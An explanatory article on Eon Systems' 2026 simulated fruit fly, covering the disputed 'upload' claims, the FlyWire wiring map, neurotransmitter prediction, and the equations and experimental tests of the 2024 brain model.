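# Eon Systems' simulated fruit fly: a whole-brain model driving a virtual body

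## What Eon Systems showed in March 2026

Eon Systems is a San Francisco company that wants to copy brains into computers, starting with a fruit fly's and working up to a human's. In March 2026 it released videos of an animated fly that walks, cleans itself and eats in a virtual arena while a simplified computer model of an adult fly's brain sends it commands. The company's chief executive called this an uploaded animal, but many neuroscientists disagreed, some angrily.

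The species is *Drosophila melanogaster*, the small fly that gathers on ripe fruit. Neuroscientists have studied it for decades because its brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells, is small enough to map, yet the fly can learn, navigate and court mates. Eon combined three things that academic groups had published by the end of 2024: a complete wiring map of the fly brain, a simulation that runs on that map, and a virtual fly body with jointed legs.

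### The video

In the left half of the picture, a fly walks around a sandpit looking for food, which Eon drew as slices of banana. The fly finds its way by taste cues that the viewer cannot see, according to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Virtual dust collects on its body as it walks, and it stops to brush its antennae with its forelegs. It then walks to the banana and eats.

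The fly does nothing else. It does not take off, walk backward or flee. Eon had seen signs of an escape response when it ran the brain model without a body: neurons that detect an approaching object excited neurons that trigger escape. But Eon had not yet given the body a way to act on those signals.

On the right of the screen, a cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers above the caption "simultaneous brain emulation", a layout Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston describes in a critical post, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026). The flicker is mostly not the activity that moves the fly, though a viewer would naturally assume it is. Eon used two brain models. One covers the whole brain and switches the body's behaviours on and off. The other covers only the visual system, and the dots show its activity, as the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points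 out. Eon feeds the visual model's output into the whole-brain model, but concedes that this activity is for now somewhat "decorative" and has little influence on what the fly does.

### Three posts in four days

The first clip came from Alex Wissner-Gross, whom Eon's technical post describes as "co-founder and founding advisor" and whom Eon Systems lists on its home page among the advisors. Wissner-Gross also writes a newsletter, *The Innermost Loop*, and there the clip had a companion essay, "The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload". Barrientos, in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, dates the announcement to 7 March. The essay was certainly out by the next morning, when Clark (2026), in *The First whole-brain emulation*, quoted it to a mailing list. (Zeleznikow-Johnston puts a couple of days between this clip and the chief executive's post of 8 March, so it may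 have gone up slightly earlier.)

Wissner-Gross claimed the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". In this field, an emulation copies a system's inner workings in enough detail to behave as the original would, a much stricter standard than a simulation has to meet. Wissner-Gross also told readers in the essay that they were looking at "a copy of a biological brain", not an animation, and Tangermann (2026) quotes this passage at length in *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Wissner-Gross credited the earlier work in two paragraphs that Human Progress reprinted. They name the 2024 brain model and the virtual body, and describe the advance as connecting the two, so that the model's motor outputs, which had not been connected to anything, could move a body.

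On 8 March, chief executive Michael Andregg posted a different cut of the video with the words *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), which drew most of the attention that followed. Further down the thread he made the full claim, writing, "This is, in our view, a real uploaded animal." Uploading here means transferring a particular animal or person into a computer. Andregg acknowledged that the scan behind the wiring map covered the brain but not the rest of the body, so Eon could not trace the neurons that drive the legs. He also acknowledged that the fly cannot form long-term memories, because the model neurons have no rule for changing their connections. He claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly but did not define the term.

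Elon Musk replied "wow", and millions of people saw the posts. A reporter for The Verge asked Andregg for details and received a link to a blog post that Eon had just published (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, The Verge, 2026). This technical post, dated 10 March, was much more cautious than the earlier posts. In it, Eon never describes the fly as "uploaded". The company calls it "very much a work-in-progress", describes the project as the integration of existing brain and body models, and sets out the limitations at some length. It also warns readers against taking the fly as proof that wiring alone could reproduce everything a fly does.

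However, Eon did not retract the earlier wording, and Andregg stood by it when The Verge asked again. As a result, two different accounts of the software, both from Eon, have circulated since that week. The technical post is the better guide to what Eon built because it is the only one of the three that explains how the parts fit together.

### The company and the team

Eon Systems PBC is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its slogan is "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence", and it plans to move on from the fly to a mouse. Untapped Ventures, an investor in Eon, describes Andregg as a three-time founder with a background in DNA sequencing and artificial neural networks. The chief science officer, Aurelia Song, also leads Nectome, a company that studies how brains physically store memories.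 Eon's advisors include the geneticist George Church, the neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the economist Robin Hanson.

None of these people is on the technical post's list of those who did the work, which names Scott Harris, Aarav Sinha, Viktor Toth, Alexis Pomares and Philip Shiu. Shiu led the team that published the 2024 brain model in *Nature*, before Eon put that model in a body. He has also been more careful with words than Andregg or Wissner-Gross. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, identified as Eon's head of engineering, agrees that the fly is not "a full blown copy" and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

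Some specialists had known about the virtual fly for months before it surprised people on social media in March 2026. Early in 2025 Eon approached two University of Washington researchers, Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill, about a collaboration, but it never happened. Later that year Brunton saw the company present a poster on the fly at the Society for Neuroscience's annual conference. These specialists knew the project as one of several attempts to put a fly's wiring into a simulated body, and only the word "uploaded" was new to them in March.

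### What Eon published and what it did not

The claims came with two short videos, the essay, Andregg's thread and then the blog post, but no scientific paper. Eon put code for the brain model on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, but that model dates from the 2024 *Nature* paper. Eon had not released the new code, which joins the brain to the body, when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared later in March. The company also published no measurements for comparing the virtual fly's walking, grooming or feeding with a living fly's.

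The missing code matters because the simulation depends on values that Eon acknowledges it chose by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. These include how strongly a virtual drop of sugar stimulates the fly's taste neurons and how sharply the body turns when a given neuron fires. Different values could change the fly's behavior, and without the originals nobody outside the company can rerun the demonstration or find out how much tuning it needed.

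*You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to reproduce the simulation. The hobbyist connected the available brain code to the same virtual body and, after about three days, had a five-second clip of a fly that hop-shuffles forward and turns slightly left. Attempts at grooming made the front legs flail. This isn't evidence against Eon's version, since the hobbyist was a self-described non-neuroscientist working on a laptop, but it gives some idea of how much Eon's result depends on the part it did not release.

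On 25 November 2026, Mauricio Muñoz Arias, an engineer at the University of Groningen, published *The cyborg fly*, a study of simulated flies that run on full wiring maps. *The cyborg fly* describes Eon's work as "a company demonstration", and its only source for that work is the company's web page, under the names of the same five people. Eon appears to have published no paper, joining code or set of measurements by that date.

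### Neurons, brain and nerve cord

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals by firing spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A given neuron's spikes are much alike, so much of the information is in its firing rate, measured in spikes per second, or hertz. In an example Muñoz Arias gives from the 2024 brain model, he stimulated the neurons that taste sugar at 100 hertz, and a neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), fired at 66.5 hertz. When he doubled the stimulation, MN9's rate rose to 91.3 hertz, a less than proportional increase.

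Neurons pass signals to one another at contact points called synapses, where a spike in one cell usually releases a chemical that acts on the next. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. Feeding needs both kinds, because a fly that tastes sugar should extend its proboscis unless the food is also bitter. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which bitter signals suppress MN9's response to sugar, as they do in the living animal.

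A connectome, or "wiring" map, shows which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Researchers can also use the images from which the map was made to predict which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The connectome does not record how individual neurons behave over time or how the fly's internal state alters their responses. For this reason, Minnick and colleagues treat it as an open question how much of a nervous system's function follows from its wiring.

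Sensory neurons turn taste, touch, smell or light into spikes, and motor neurons make muscles contract. The nervous system between them has two parts, the brain and the nerve cord. The nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, runs through the body behind the head and contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. More than a thousand descending neurons carry commands from the brain to the cord. Some have a well-known function, such as DNa02, a pair of neurons with one on each side. When one of the two is active, the walking fly turns toward that side.

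A command of this kind specifies very little about how the legs should move. To turn left, a fly has to lift, swing and plant its six legs in the right order, with shorter steps on one side than on the other, while keeping its balance. In a living fly, the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord coordinate these movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord because its wiring map covers only the brain. When the brain model signals a left turn, a ready-made program in the virtual body, known as a motor controller, produces the steps. Feeding is a partial exception because the map includes MN9, a motor neuron in the head, so Eon could read the feeding command from it.

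The fly's surroundings are software too. Eon simulated them in MuJoCo, a physics engine, which is a program that calculates how objects move when forces act on them. Video games use similar programs, but MuJoCo models friction, weight and contact more accurately. The fly's virtual body has 87 joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. When a leg pushes against the ground, MuJoCo calculates how the body moves, and the new position changes what the fly tastes or touches next.

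The steps on the screen therefore depend on the connectome, the motor controllers and the values that Eon picked by hand to link the two, and nobody can tell from the video how much each contributes. Zeleznikow-Johnston illustrates this with a thought experiment in which three rules replace the brain model: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward. The body already has programs for all of these, so the video would look much the same. The post allows that the brain model may well be doing something fly-like inside, but the video would look no different if it were not.

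## The wiring map behind the simulation

The wiring in Eon's brain model comes from a real fly, a seven-day-old female. A team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia sliced and photographed her brain, and published the images in 2018. The FlyWire consortium, a much larger group with its main teams at Princeton and Cambridge, then turned the images into a wiring map, or connectome, which it published in October 2024. Hundreds of people from more than 50 laboratories worked on FlyWire, including Philip Shiu. Eon used FlyWire's finished map, which anyone can download.

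### Slicing and photographing one brain

A fly's neurons branch into threads so fine that only an electron microscope can show all of them. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018), in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, soaked fly brains in heavy metals, which label the membranes around cells, and set them in resin. After checking the blocks with X-rays they chose one brain and cut it with a diamond knife into 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and the whole brain is about a quarter of a millimetre deep.)

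Their microscopes sent a beam of electrons through each slice and recorded the result in overlapping pictures, with each pixel covering 4 nanometres of tissue. The team lost only 12 slices and collected about 21 million pictures, or 106 terabytes of data. Each slice was ten times as thick as a pixel was wide, so a thin branch could shift noticeably from one slice to the next, which made it harder to follow.

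### Tracing the neurons

Cutting and handling had distorted the slices, so FlyWire first had to realign them. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), the group used one neural network to correct the shifts between slices and another to find the boundaries between cells. Software then joined the regions inside those boundaries from slice to slice, forming three-dimensional pieces.

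Many of the pieces were wrong. Some fused parts of two neurons, and others were branches that the software had cut off from their cell. People had to find and fix these errors by eye. Biologists began with the neurons they were studying, and paid proofreaders at Princeton, Cambridge and two outside companies did most of the rest. Volunteers also helped, many recruited from the top players of Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons. The map took 3,013,513 edits at an average of 79 seconds each, or about 33 person-years of work. Dorkenwald and colleagues call this a rough estimate because the work was spread across many people in different places, who proofread in different ways and mixed proofreading with analysis.

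To check the result, expert proofreaders went over 826 randomly chosen neurons again. Measured by volume, the first version scored 99.2% against the corrected one. This slightly overstates the map's quality, because most of a neuron's volume is in its thick main branches, while most of its incoming synapses are on thin twigs. Proofreaders had concentrated on the main branches and added twigs only when they came across them or when somebody asked, so the map assigns about 94% of the detected sending sites to a known neuron but only about 45% of the receiving sites. Raising the second figure to 50% would require proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments.

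### Finding synapses and naming cells

A neural network identified the synapses in the wiring map. An independent group had trained it on 1,965 examples from three small cubes of tissue, all in one region of the brain. The network produced about 244 million candidates, and FlyWire kept about 130 million after removing duplicates and doubtful cases. Detection is less accurate for some kinds of cell than for others. Sensory neurons are among the worst affected, which matters for a simulated fly because taste and touch enter the model through them.

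The last step was to name the cells. Fly brains are so alike that a biologist can often find the same neuron, with the same shape and in the same place, in different flies. This let the consortium sort the neurons into more than 8,400 types, starting from the types in an earlier map of part of the brain. Simulating feeding requires these labels, because they identify which neurons detect sugar and which one is MN9.

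During the labelling, several members of the consortium noticed that a lopsided structure in the fly's brain was on the wrong side. The original images turned out to be mirror-reversed. FlyWire corrected the labels but could not flip the images, so a simulation has to use the corrected labels if its virtual fly is to turn left when the left DNa02 neuron fires.

### Predicting which connections excite and which inhibit

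A wiring map is of little use for simulation unless it shows whether each connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. If a neuron has 50 synapses onto MN9, its activity might make the fly feed or stop it from feeding, and the synapse count doesn't show which. The effect depends on the neurotransmitter, the chemical that the sending neuron releases, and on the receptors on the receiving neuron. In flies, acetylcholine excites and GABA inhibits, while glutamate can do either.

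Experts can't reliably tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses by their appearance in insects, as they can in many larger animals. Laboratory tests can identify a neuron's transmitter, but they can take weeks per cell type and had covered only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the central brain. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a neural network to identify transmitters from electron microscope images. They collected neurons whose transmitter was already known, found the same neurons in the images, and cut out a small cube of image around each sending site. The network learned to assign each cube to one of six transmitters: acetylcholine, GABA, glutamate, dopamine, serotonin or octopamine.

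On neurons left out of its training data, the network was right for 87% of individual synapses. Most neurons release only one of these six chemicals, so the researchers could assign each neuron the most common prediction among its synapses, which raised the accuracy to 94% for whole neurons. In a broader check against published results for 624 cell types, 91% of the predictions were correct.

To identify the visual cues that the network used and people had missed, Eckstein and colleagues used a second program to alter an image just enough to change the network's answer, then compared the two versions. Acetylcholine synapses, for example, have a brighter gap between the two cells, and glutamate synapses have slightly larger packets of transmitter than GABA synapses. The team confirmed these differences on unaltered images, but they don't fully explain the network's performance, since a simple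 classifier that used only three such features did much worse.

The network's predictions were least reliable for serotonin, where they were correct for only 33% of the known serotonin cell types. The network also labelled the Kenyon cells, a large class of neurons involved in memory, as releasing dopamine when they release acetylcholine.

Many of these mistakes do not affect the brain model, though, because it uses only the sign. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its sending sites were classified as releasing GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. A Kenyon cell counts as excitatory whether its label is dopamine or acetylcholine. Confusing GABA with glutamate, the network's most common mistake, does not change the sign either. Wrong labels therefore probably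 give fewer neurons the wrong sign than the 6% error rate suggests.

Glutamate is a bigger problem, and a better image classifier would not solve it. About 24% of the neurons in the map are predicted to release glutamate, and the brain model treats them all as inhibitory. This is a reasonable default, since most reported cases in the fly's central brain are inhibitory. But Eckstein and colleagues calculated from genetic data that about 80% of central brain neurons express genes for both an inhibitory glutamate receptor and at least one excitatory one, so the same glutamate neuron could excite one partner and inhibit another. When Shiu and colleagues made all glutamate excitatory instead, many of the model's predictions held, but bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

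### How many neurons, and 50 million of what?

Readers of the coverage of Eon's fly will have met several different neuron counts. They are less contradictory than they look.

| Figure | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125,000 | The abstract of Shiu and colleagues; Eon's announcement | An earlier release of the map, in round numbers |
| 127,400 | The methods of Shiu and colleagues | The neurons in the 2024 brain model |
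| 139,255 | Dorkenwald and colleagues | The full published map |
| About 140,000 | Eon's technical post | The full map, rounded |

FlyWire released its map in numbered versions as proofreading went on. Shiu and colleagues built their model on version 630, and the full map is version 783. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* lists 127,978 neurons in version 630, a few hundred more than Shiu and colleagues modelled, presumably because the two groups filtered the release differently. In that version the central brain was finished, but the optic lobes, which process vision, were only about 80% complete. Most of the missing cells were photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye. Version 783 has about 9% more neurons but only about 3% more connections, where a connection is a pair of neurons that share at least five synapses.

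The difference should therefore matter little for taste or grooming, but it could matter for vision, so it would be useful to know which version Eon ran. Eon's technical post gives a figure of 140,000, which may mean that the company had moved the model to the full map, or only that it was citing the number of neurons in a fly's brain.

The "50 million connections" are synapses, not pairs of connected neurons. The full map has 54.5 million synapses, and two neurons often share many. Dorkenwald and colleagues count about 2.7 million connections, defining a connection as one neuron making at least five synapses onto another. They chose five as a cautious threshold because a single detected synapse is more likely to be an error. The strongest connection in the brain has more than 2,400 synapses.

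Of the 130 million synapses detected in the fly's brain, FlyWire could identify the neurons on both sides of 54.5 million, or roughly two in five. Most of the others are on twigs that have not been attached to a neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues argue that the map still contains nearly all strong connections, meaning those of ten or more synapses. But the proportion of synapses attached to neurons varies between brain regions, so a simulation that sets connection strength by synapse count will underestimate connections in some regions more than in others.

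### What the map leaves out

Even a perfect version of this map would not be enough to simulate a brain. Modelers have to fill the gaps with assumptions, and the 2024 brain model generally uses the simplest ones available.

The map's most obvious omission is the nerve cord and the body. It contains 1,303 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, but it ends at the neck and doesn't show which cells they contact below it. The modeller therefore has to assume what each command does to the legs. The map also cuts off 2,362 ascending neurons, which bring signals from the body up to the brain. In the brain model a neuron stays silent unless something drives it, so these cells carry no information about the legs unless the modeller supplies it. Feeding is least affected, because the map includes the taste neurons' connections and the motor neurons of the proboscis. This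 is partly why Shiu and colleagues started with feeding.

The map also lacks electrical synapses, or gap junctions, where current flows directly from one neuron into another. They are too small to identify at FlyWire's resolution, although the wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* includes them. The brain model assumes that the fly has none.

The map records how many synapses two neurons share but not how strong each one is. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, it leaves out how much current a synapse passes and how long the signal takes to cross. The brain model gives every synapse the same strength and the same delay, so a connection with 20 synapses is exactly twice as strong as one with 10. More synapses do tend to mean a stronger connection, other things being equal. But other things are often not equal. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite evidence that an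 inhibitory synapse in the fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, whereas the brain model gives both the same weight. (The next section sets out the equations.)

Neuromodulators are a harder problem because their effects do not follow the wiring. The fly has about 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones, and some act on neurons far from the cell that released them. The map does not show which neurons release which peptides, or which neurons respond. Dopamine, serotonin and octopamine are among the predicted transmitters, but the brain model treats them as ordinary excitatory signals. The model does not represent hunger, thirst or sleepiness. A living fly extends its proboscis to sugar when it is hungry, so a modeller who stimulates the sugar neurons and expects the simulated fly to eat is in effect assuming that it is hungry.

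Neurons also differ in electrical properties that the images don't show, such as how much input they need before they fire. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same values, taken from earlier recordings and models, and treated each neuron as a single point. These simplifications describe some cells poorly. A visual neuron called CT1 sends signals to more than 6,000 others, and its parts probably work somewhat independently, so it may behave more like many small neurons than one big one. The model also treats every neuron as one that fires spikes, although some fly neurons never do.

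The model neurons are also silent at rest, while many real neurons fire all the time. As a result, inhibiting a resting neuron in the model has no effect.

Finally, the map shows the brain only as it was when the researchers preserved it. The brain model keeps every connection fixed, so it cannot learn. The map includes what the fly had already learned only if the learning changed which neurons were connected or how many synapses they shared. A memory that made existing synapses stronger without adding any would not show up in the synapse counts.

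How much this matters depends on the behaviour. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and determines more of what the brain does than it would in a mammal's cortex, where learning plays a larger part. On this view, a fixed map could explain much of how a fly grooms or feeds. It is likely to explain less about the mushroom body, which stores memories of smells and has wiring that varies much more between individuals.

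### Two maps that include the nerve cord

Before 2025, a researcher who wanted to follow a command from the brain to the legs had to combine maps of different flies. They would find a descending neuron in FlyWire, then look for its counterpart in a map of another fly's nerve cord. The method works for many neurons, but each match relies on the researcher's judgement.

Two newer maps remove the need for this. BANC (Brain and Nerve Cord), released in 2025, covers both parts of the nervous system in a single adult female. Because FlyWire's fly was also female, BANC is the more direct extension of the map Eon used.

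The other map, MaleCNS, comes from a male fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, preprint, October 2025) first described it. It was formally launched on 3 September 2026, the same day the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology published *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. The map contains 166,691 neurons in 11,691 types. The team ran seven electron microscopes for 13 months, using a method that gives the same 8-nanometre resolution in all three directions and so avoids FlyWire's problem with thick slices. Proofreading took 44 person-years.

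The main gain is that the neck is intact, so a researcher can trace connections from a smell neuron in the antenna, through the brain and down a descending neuron, to the motor neurons of a front leg, all in one fly. Berg and colleagues did this for every sense and every group of muscles. They found that the neurons running through the neck are a bottleneck, and that many of them combine several senses or serve several parts of the body rather than just relaying messages. Ascending neurons also make about as many synapses onto the nerve cord's own cells as descending neurons do. A simulation of only the brain omits these pathways through the neck and nerve cord.

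MaleCNS also allows researchers to check how well one fly represents another. Berg and colleagues compared it with the female maps and found 7,205 cell types that looked the same in both sexes, 114 that differed between them, 262 that occurred only in the male and 69 that occurred only in the female. The differences are concentrated in the higher parts of the brain, while the sensory and motor neurons are largely alike. A model of walking or feeding based on one sex should therefore apply fairly well to the other, but a model of courtship would not.

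In other respects the new map has the same gaps as FlyWire. It identifies the neurons on both sides of only about 40% of its detected synapses, almost the same share as in FlyWire. Its neurotransmitters are also predicted from images. It leaves out electrical synapses and muscles, although its labels record which muscle many of the motor neurons control. Eon's fly of March 2026 used neither MaleCNS nor BANC.

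## How the brain model works and how it was tested in living flies

The 2024 brain model simulates neural activity from FlyWire's wiring map, using the same two equations and firing rule for each of its 127,400 neurons. Shiu and colleagues did not train the model. They took all but one of its settings from earlier work on flies, then compared its predictions with what living flies do when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off.

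### The equations

Each model neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up its inputs as a change in voltage, which slowly fades, and fires when the voltage passes a threshold. At rest, the inside of the neuron is 52 millivolts (mV) more negative than the outside. Excitatory input makes this difference smaller, and inhibitory input makes it larger.

Two quantities describe a neuron at any moment. One is its voltage, *v*. The other is *g*, the input that it has recently received from other neurons, also in millivolts. They change over time as follows:

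dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here dv/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes, and v₀ is the resting voltage. Without input, *g* is zero and *v* returns toward v₀, which is the leak. When *g* is not zero, *v* moves toward v₀ + g instead. *T* sets how slowly the voltage responds. In the second equation, the input fades to about 37% of its value over each interval of length τ.

When *v* passes the threshold, the neuron fires a spike. Its voltage then returns to rest, its *g* returns to zero, and it does not respond to input for a short refractory period. After a delay, the spike changes the *g* of every neuron that the firing neuron contacts. Each synapse between the two cells adds 0.275 mV if the firing neuron is excitatory and subtracts 0.275 mV if it is inhibitory. A spike through 20 excitatory synapses therefore adds 5.5 mV to the receiving neuron's *g*.

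| Setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resting voltage, v₀ | −52 mV | Where the voltage settles without input, and where it returns after a spike |
| Threshold | −45 mV | The voltage at which the neuron fires |
| Membrane time, T | 20 ms | How slowly the voltage follows its input |
| Synaptic decay, τ | 5 ms | How quickly the input fades |
| Delay | 1.8 ms | Time from a spike to its effect on the next neuron |
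| Refractory period | 2.2 ms | How long a neuron ignores input after firing |
| Weight per synapse | 0.275 mV | How much one synapse adds to or subtracts from *g* |

These values come from several sources. For example, the resting voltage, threshold and membrane time are from an earlier model of the fly's compass circuit, and the synaptic decay is from a model of smell in fly larvae. The weight per synapse was the only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 hertz would drive MN9, the feeding motor neuron, at roughly 80% of its maximum rate.

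The researchers set the weight to produce the model's basic response to sugar, so that response is not a prediction. The model is tested by its other results, such as which neurons carry the signal, what happens when one of them is silenced, and how the model responds to other tastes and to touch.

The exact weight matters fairly little for most of these tests. When Shiu and colleagues raised or lowered it by 30%, most predictions stayed the same, although they also adjusted the sensory input to compensate. The main exception was that water-sensing neurons were much less able to activate MN9 when synapses were weaker. Making inhibition 50% stronger or weaker also changed few predictions.

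But a weight chosen for one map may not suit another. Minnick and colleagues kept the weight at 0.275 mV when they built the same kind of model from BANC, the map of another female's brain and nerve cord. In that model, driving the sugar neurons at 100 hertz left MN9 silent, and driving them at 200 hertz made it fire at only 1.9 hertz. In the FlyWire model, 100 hertz had been enough to bring MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum. The difference may come partly from the maps rather than the flies, since BANC's software finds far fewer synapses for some types of cell.

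### How many synapses make a neuron fire

A resting neuron is 7 mV below its threshold, and each synapse that carries a spike to it adds 0.275 mV of input. A spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make the neuron fire, rather than the 26 you would get by dividing 7 by 0.275, because the input fades before the voltage has fully responded to it.

Suppose that one incoming spike raises *g* from zero to g₀. Solving the two equations gives the voltage above rest after *t* milliseconds:

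v − v₀ = (g₀ / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The 3 comes from the two time constants, as (20 − 5) / 5. The voltage peaks at 0.157 of g₀, about 9.2 ms after the input arrives. Raising the voltage by 7 mV therefore requires a g₀ of 44.4 mV, which requires 162 synapses. Minnick and colleagues also give "roughly 160".

Few connections are that strong. FlyWire's 2.7 million connections average at most about 20 synapses each, so one spike from one neuron rarely makes the next neuron fire. Usually several inputs have to add up, from many neurons firing together or from one firing repeatedly. If ten neurons fire at once, 17 synapses from each are enough. The table shows how many synapses a single neuron needs if it fires more than once.

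| Input from one neuron | Synapses needed |
|---|---|
| A single spike | 162 |
| Two spikes 10 ms apart | 90 |
| Regular spikes at 100 hertz | 49 |
| Regular spikes at 200 hertz | 26 |

With rapid, regular input, *g* does not have time to fade away between spikes, and the voltage settles close to the average of *g*. At 200 hertz the spikes come 5 ms apart, which is also the synaptic decay time. The average of *g* is then exactly g₀, so the simple estimate of 26 synapses is correct.

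The model is therefore very sensitive to firing rate. A chain of neurons that transmits well when its input fires quickly may transmit nothing when its input fires slowly. Shiu and colleagues therefore tested each stimulus over a range of rates, and they caution that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. They prefer to compare conditions, for example by checking whether adding a bitter taste lowers MN9's rate.

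### Sugar and the feeding motor neuron

To simulate a taste, Shiu and colleagues made the chosen sensory neurons fire at random times with a fixed average rate. They simulated one second of activity 30 times for each experiment and averaged the results. For sugar, they stimulated only the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the proboscis. There are about 20 of these cells, according to *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which describes a version of the model for a brain-inspired computer chip.

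Only 45 of the 127,400 neurons responded at 10 hertz, and only 455 at 200 hertz. The responding neurons included MN9 and three other motor neurons of the proboscis. The MN9 on the side opposite the sugar fired faster than the one on the same side, which fits earlier behavioral experiments in which flies curved the proboscis toward food they tasted on one side. The researchers did not build in this difference when they chose the weight.

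To check that the response depended on the fly's own wiring, the researchers also shuffled the connection weights at random, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections, and drove the sugar neurons at 100 hertz. MN9 fired in every run with the real weights but in only 1 of 100 shuffled networks.

This shows that not every network with the same mix of weights would work. But the test is fairly easy. Even with the real weights, sugar reaches fewer than 1 neuron in 200, so it is no surprise that it seldom reaches one particular neuron after a shuffle. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) describes another problem with such comparisons: tuning a setting until the real wiring works, then using the same setting for the shuffled wiring, tends to favor the real wiring. Shiu and colleagues had chosen their weight to make MN9 respond to sugar at 100 hertz, which is the same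 response that the control measured. The result therefore doesn't show how many shuffled networks would have passed with a weight chosen for them.

### Ten known types of feeding neuron

A harder test is whether the model identifies the neurons between the sugar sensors and MN9. Much of the evidence about these neurons comes from *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* (2022), in which Shiu, Sterne and colleagues traced the pathway by hand in the same electron microscope images and then tested the cells in living flies.

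The team used optogenetics, a method of genetically modifying an animal so that light controls chosen neurons. Red light switched on a single type of neuron in some flies, and green light silenced it in others. A neuron is *sufficient* for feeding if switching it on makes the fly extend its proboscis, and *required* if silencing it weakens the fly's response to sugar. The team also recorded how the neurons responded to taste using calcium imaging, in which active cells glow more brightly under a microscope.

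The 2024 study compared the model with ten types of neuron from this work, all of which are sufficient for proboscis extension. It scored the model as follows:

- All ten types responded to sugar in the model.
- Eight of the ten made MN9 fire when the researchers switched them on in the model.
- Of the five types that living flies require for feeding on sugar, three also proved to be required in the model, where the standard was a drop of at least 20% in MN9's firing. Silencing a fourth lowered the rate by less than that.

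The score of ten out of ten is slightly too high. One of the ten types, Usnea, responded to water but not to sugar in the 2022 recordings, and the 2024 study elsewhere counts the model's sugar response in Usnea as a mistake.

The model was better at finding neurons that can start feeding than at finding those that feeding requires, partly because the pathway has parallel routes, so losing one neuron type may have little effect. In both the model and living flies, silencing neurons had the largest effect when the sugar signal was weak. When flies were given a weak sugar solution, silencing any one of six neuron types reduced proboscis extension, but with a solution twice as strong, only two of the six types still had an effect when silenced.

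A broader screen covered 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region, chosen without regard to whether they were already known to affect feeding. (The next section covers its results.)

### Predictions about other tastes

The most interesting predictions concerned unsettled questions. One involved Ir94e neurons, taste neurons named after a receptor they carry. Earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model they suppressed MN9, much as bitter-sensing neurons do. The model also predicted that strong bitter input could shut MN9 down even when the sugar signal was strong, but that strong Ir94e input could not.

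Shiu and colleagues tested this in groups of about 30 flies. They offered sugar water while using light to switch on either the bitter neurons or the Ir94e neurons. Switching on either type reduced proboscis extension in response to a weak sugar solution. With a solution 20 times as strong, the bitter neurons still stopped the response but the Ir94e neurons did not, as the model had predicted.

Other laboratories have found a similar but weaker effect. Guillemin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Taste cells expressing Ionotropic Receptor 94e reciprocally impact feeding and egg laying*, activated the same neurons in four genetic lines of fly and saw less proboscis extension in the two lines that labelled the Ir94e cells more consistently. When the flies could choose between two identical sugar solutions, they preferred the one that did not trigger the light used to activate the neurons. Some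 further experiments showed only trends, and the team describes the effect as a mild aversion to food.

Guillemin and colleagues also found that activating the Ir94e neurons makes females lay more eggs. They got the idea from the wiring map, where they followed the neurons' connections to descending neurons that control egg laying. Shiu and colleagues had looked only at MN9 in their simulation, so they tested only whether the Ir94e neurons encourage or discourage feeding.

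Like the suppression of feeding by bitter taste, the Ir94e prediction holds only if the model treats glutamate as inhibitory.

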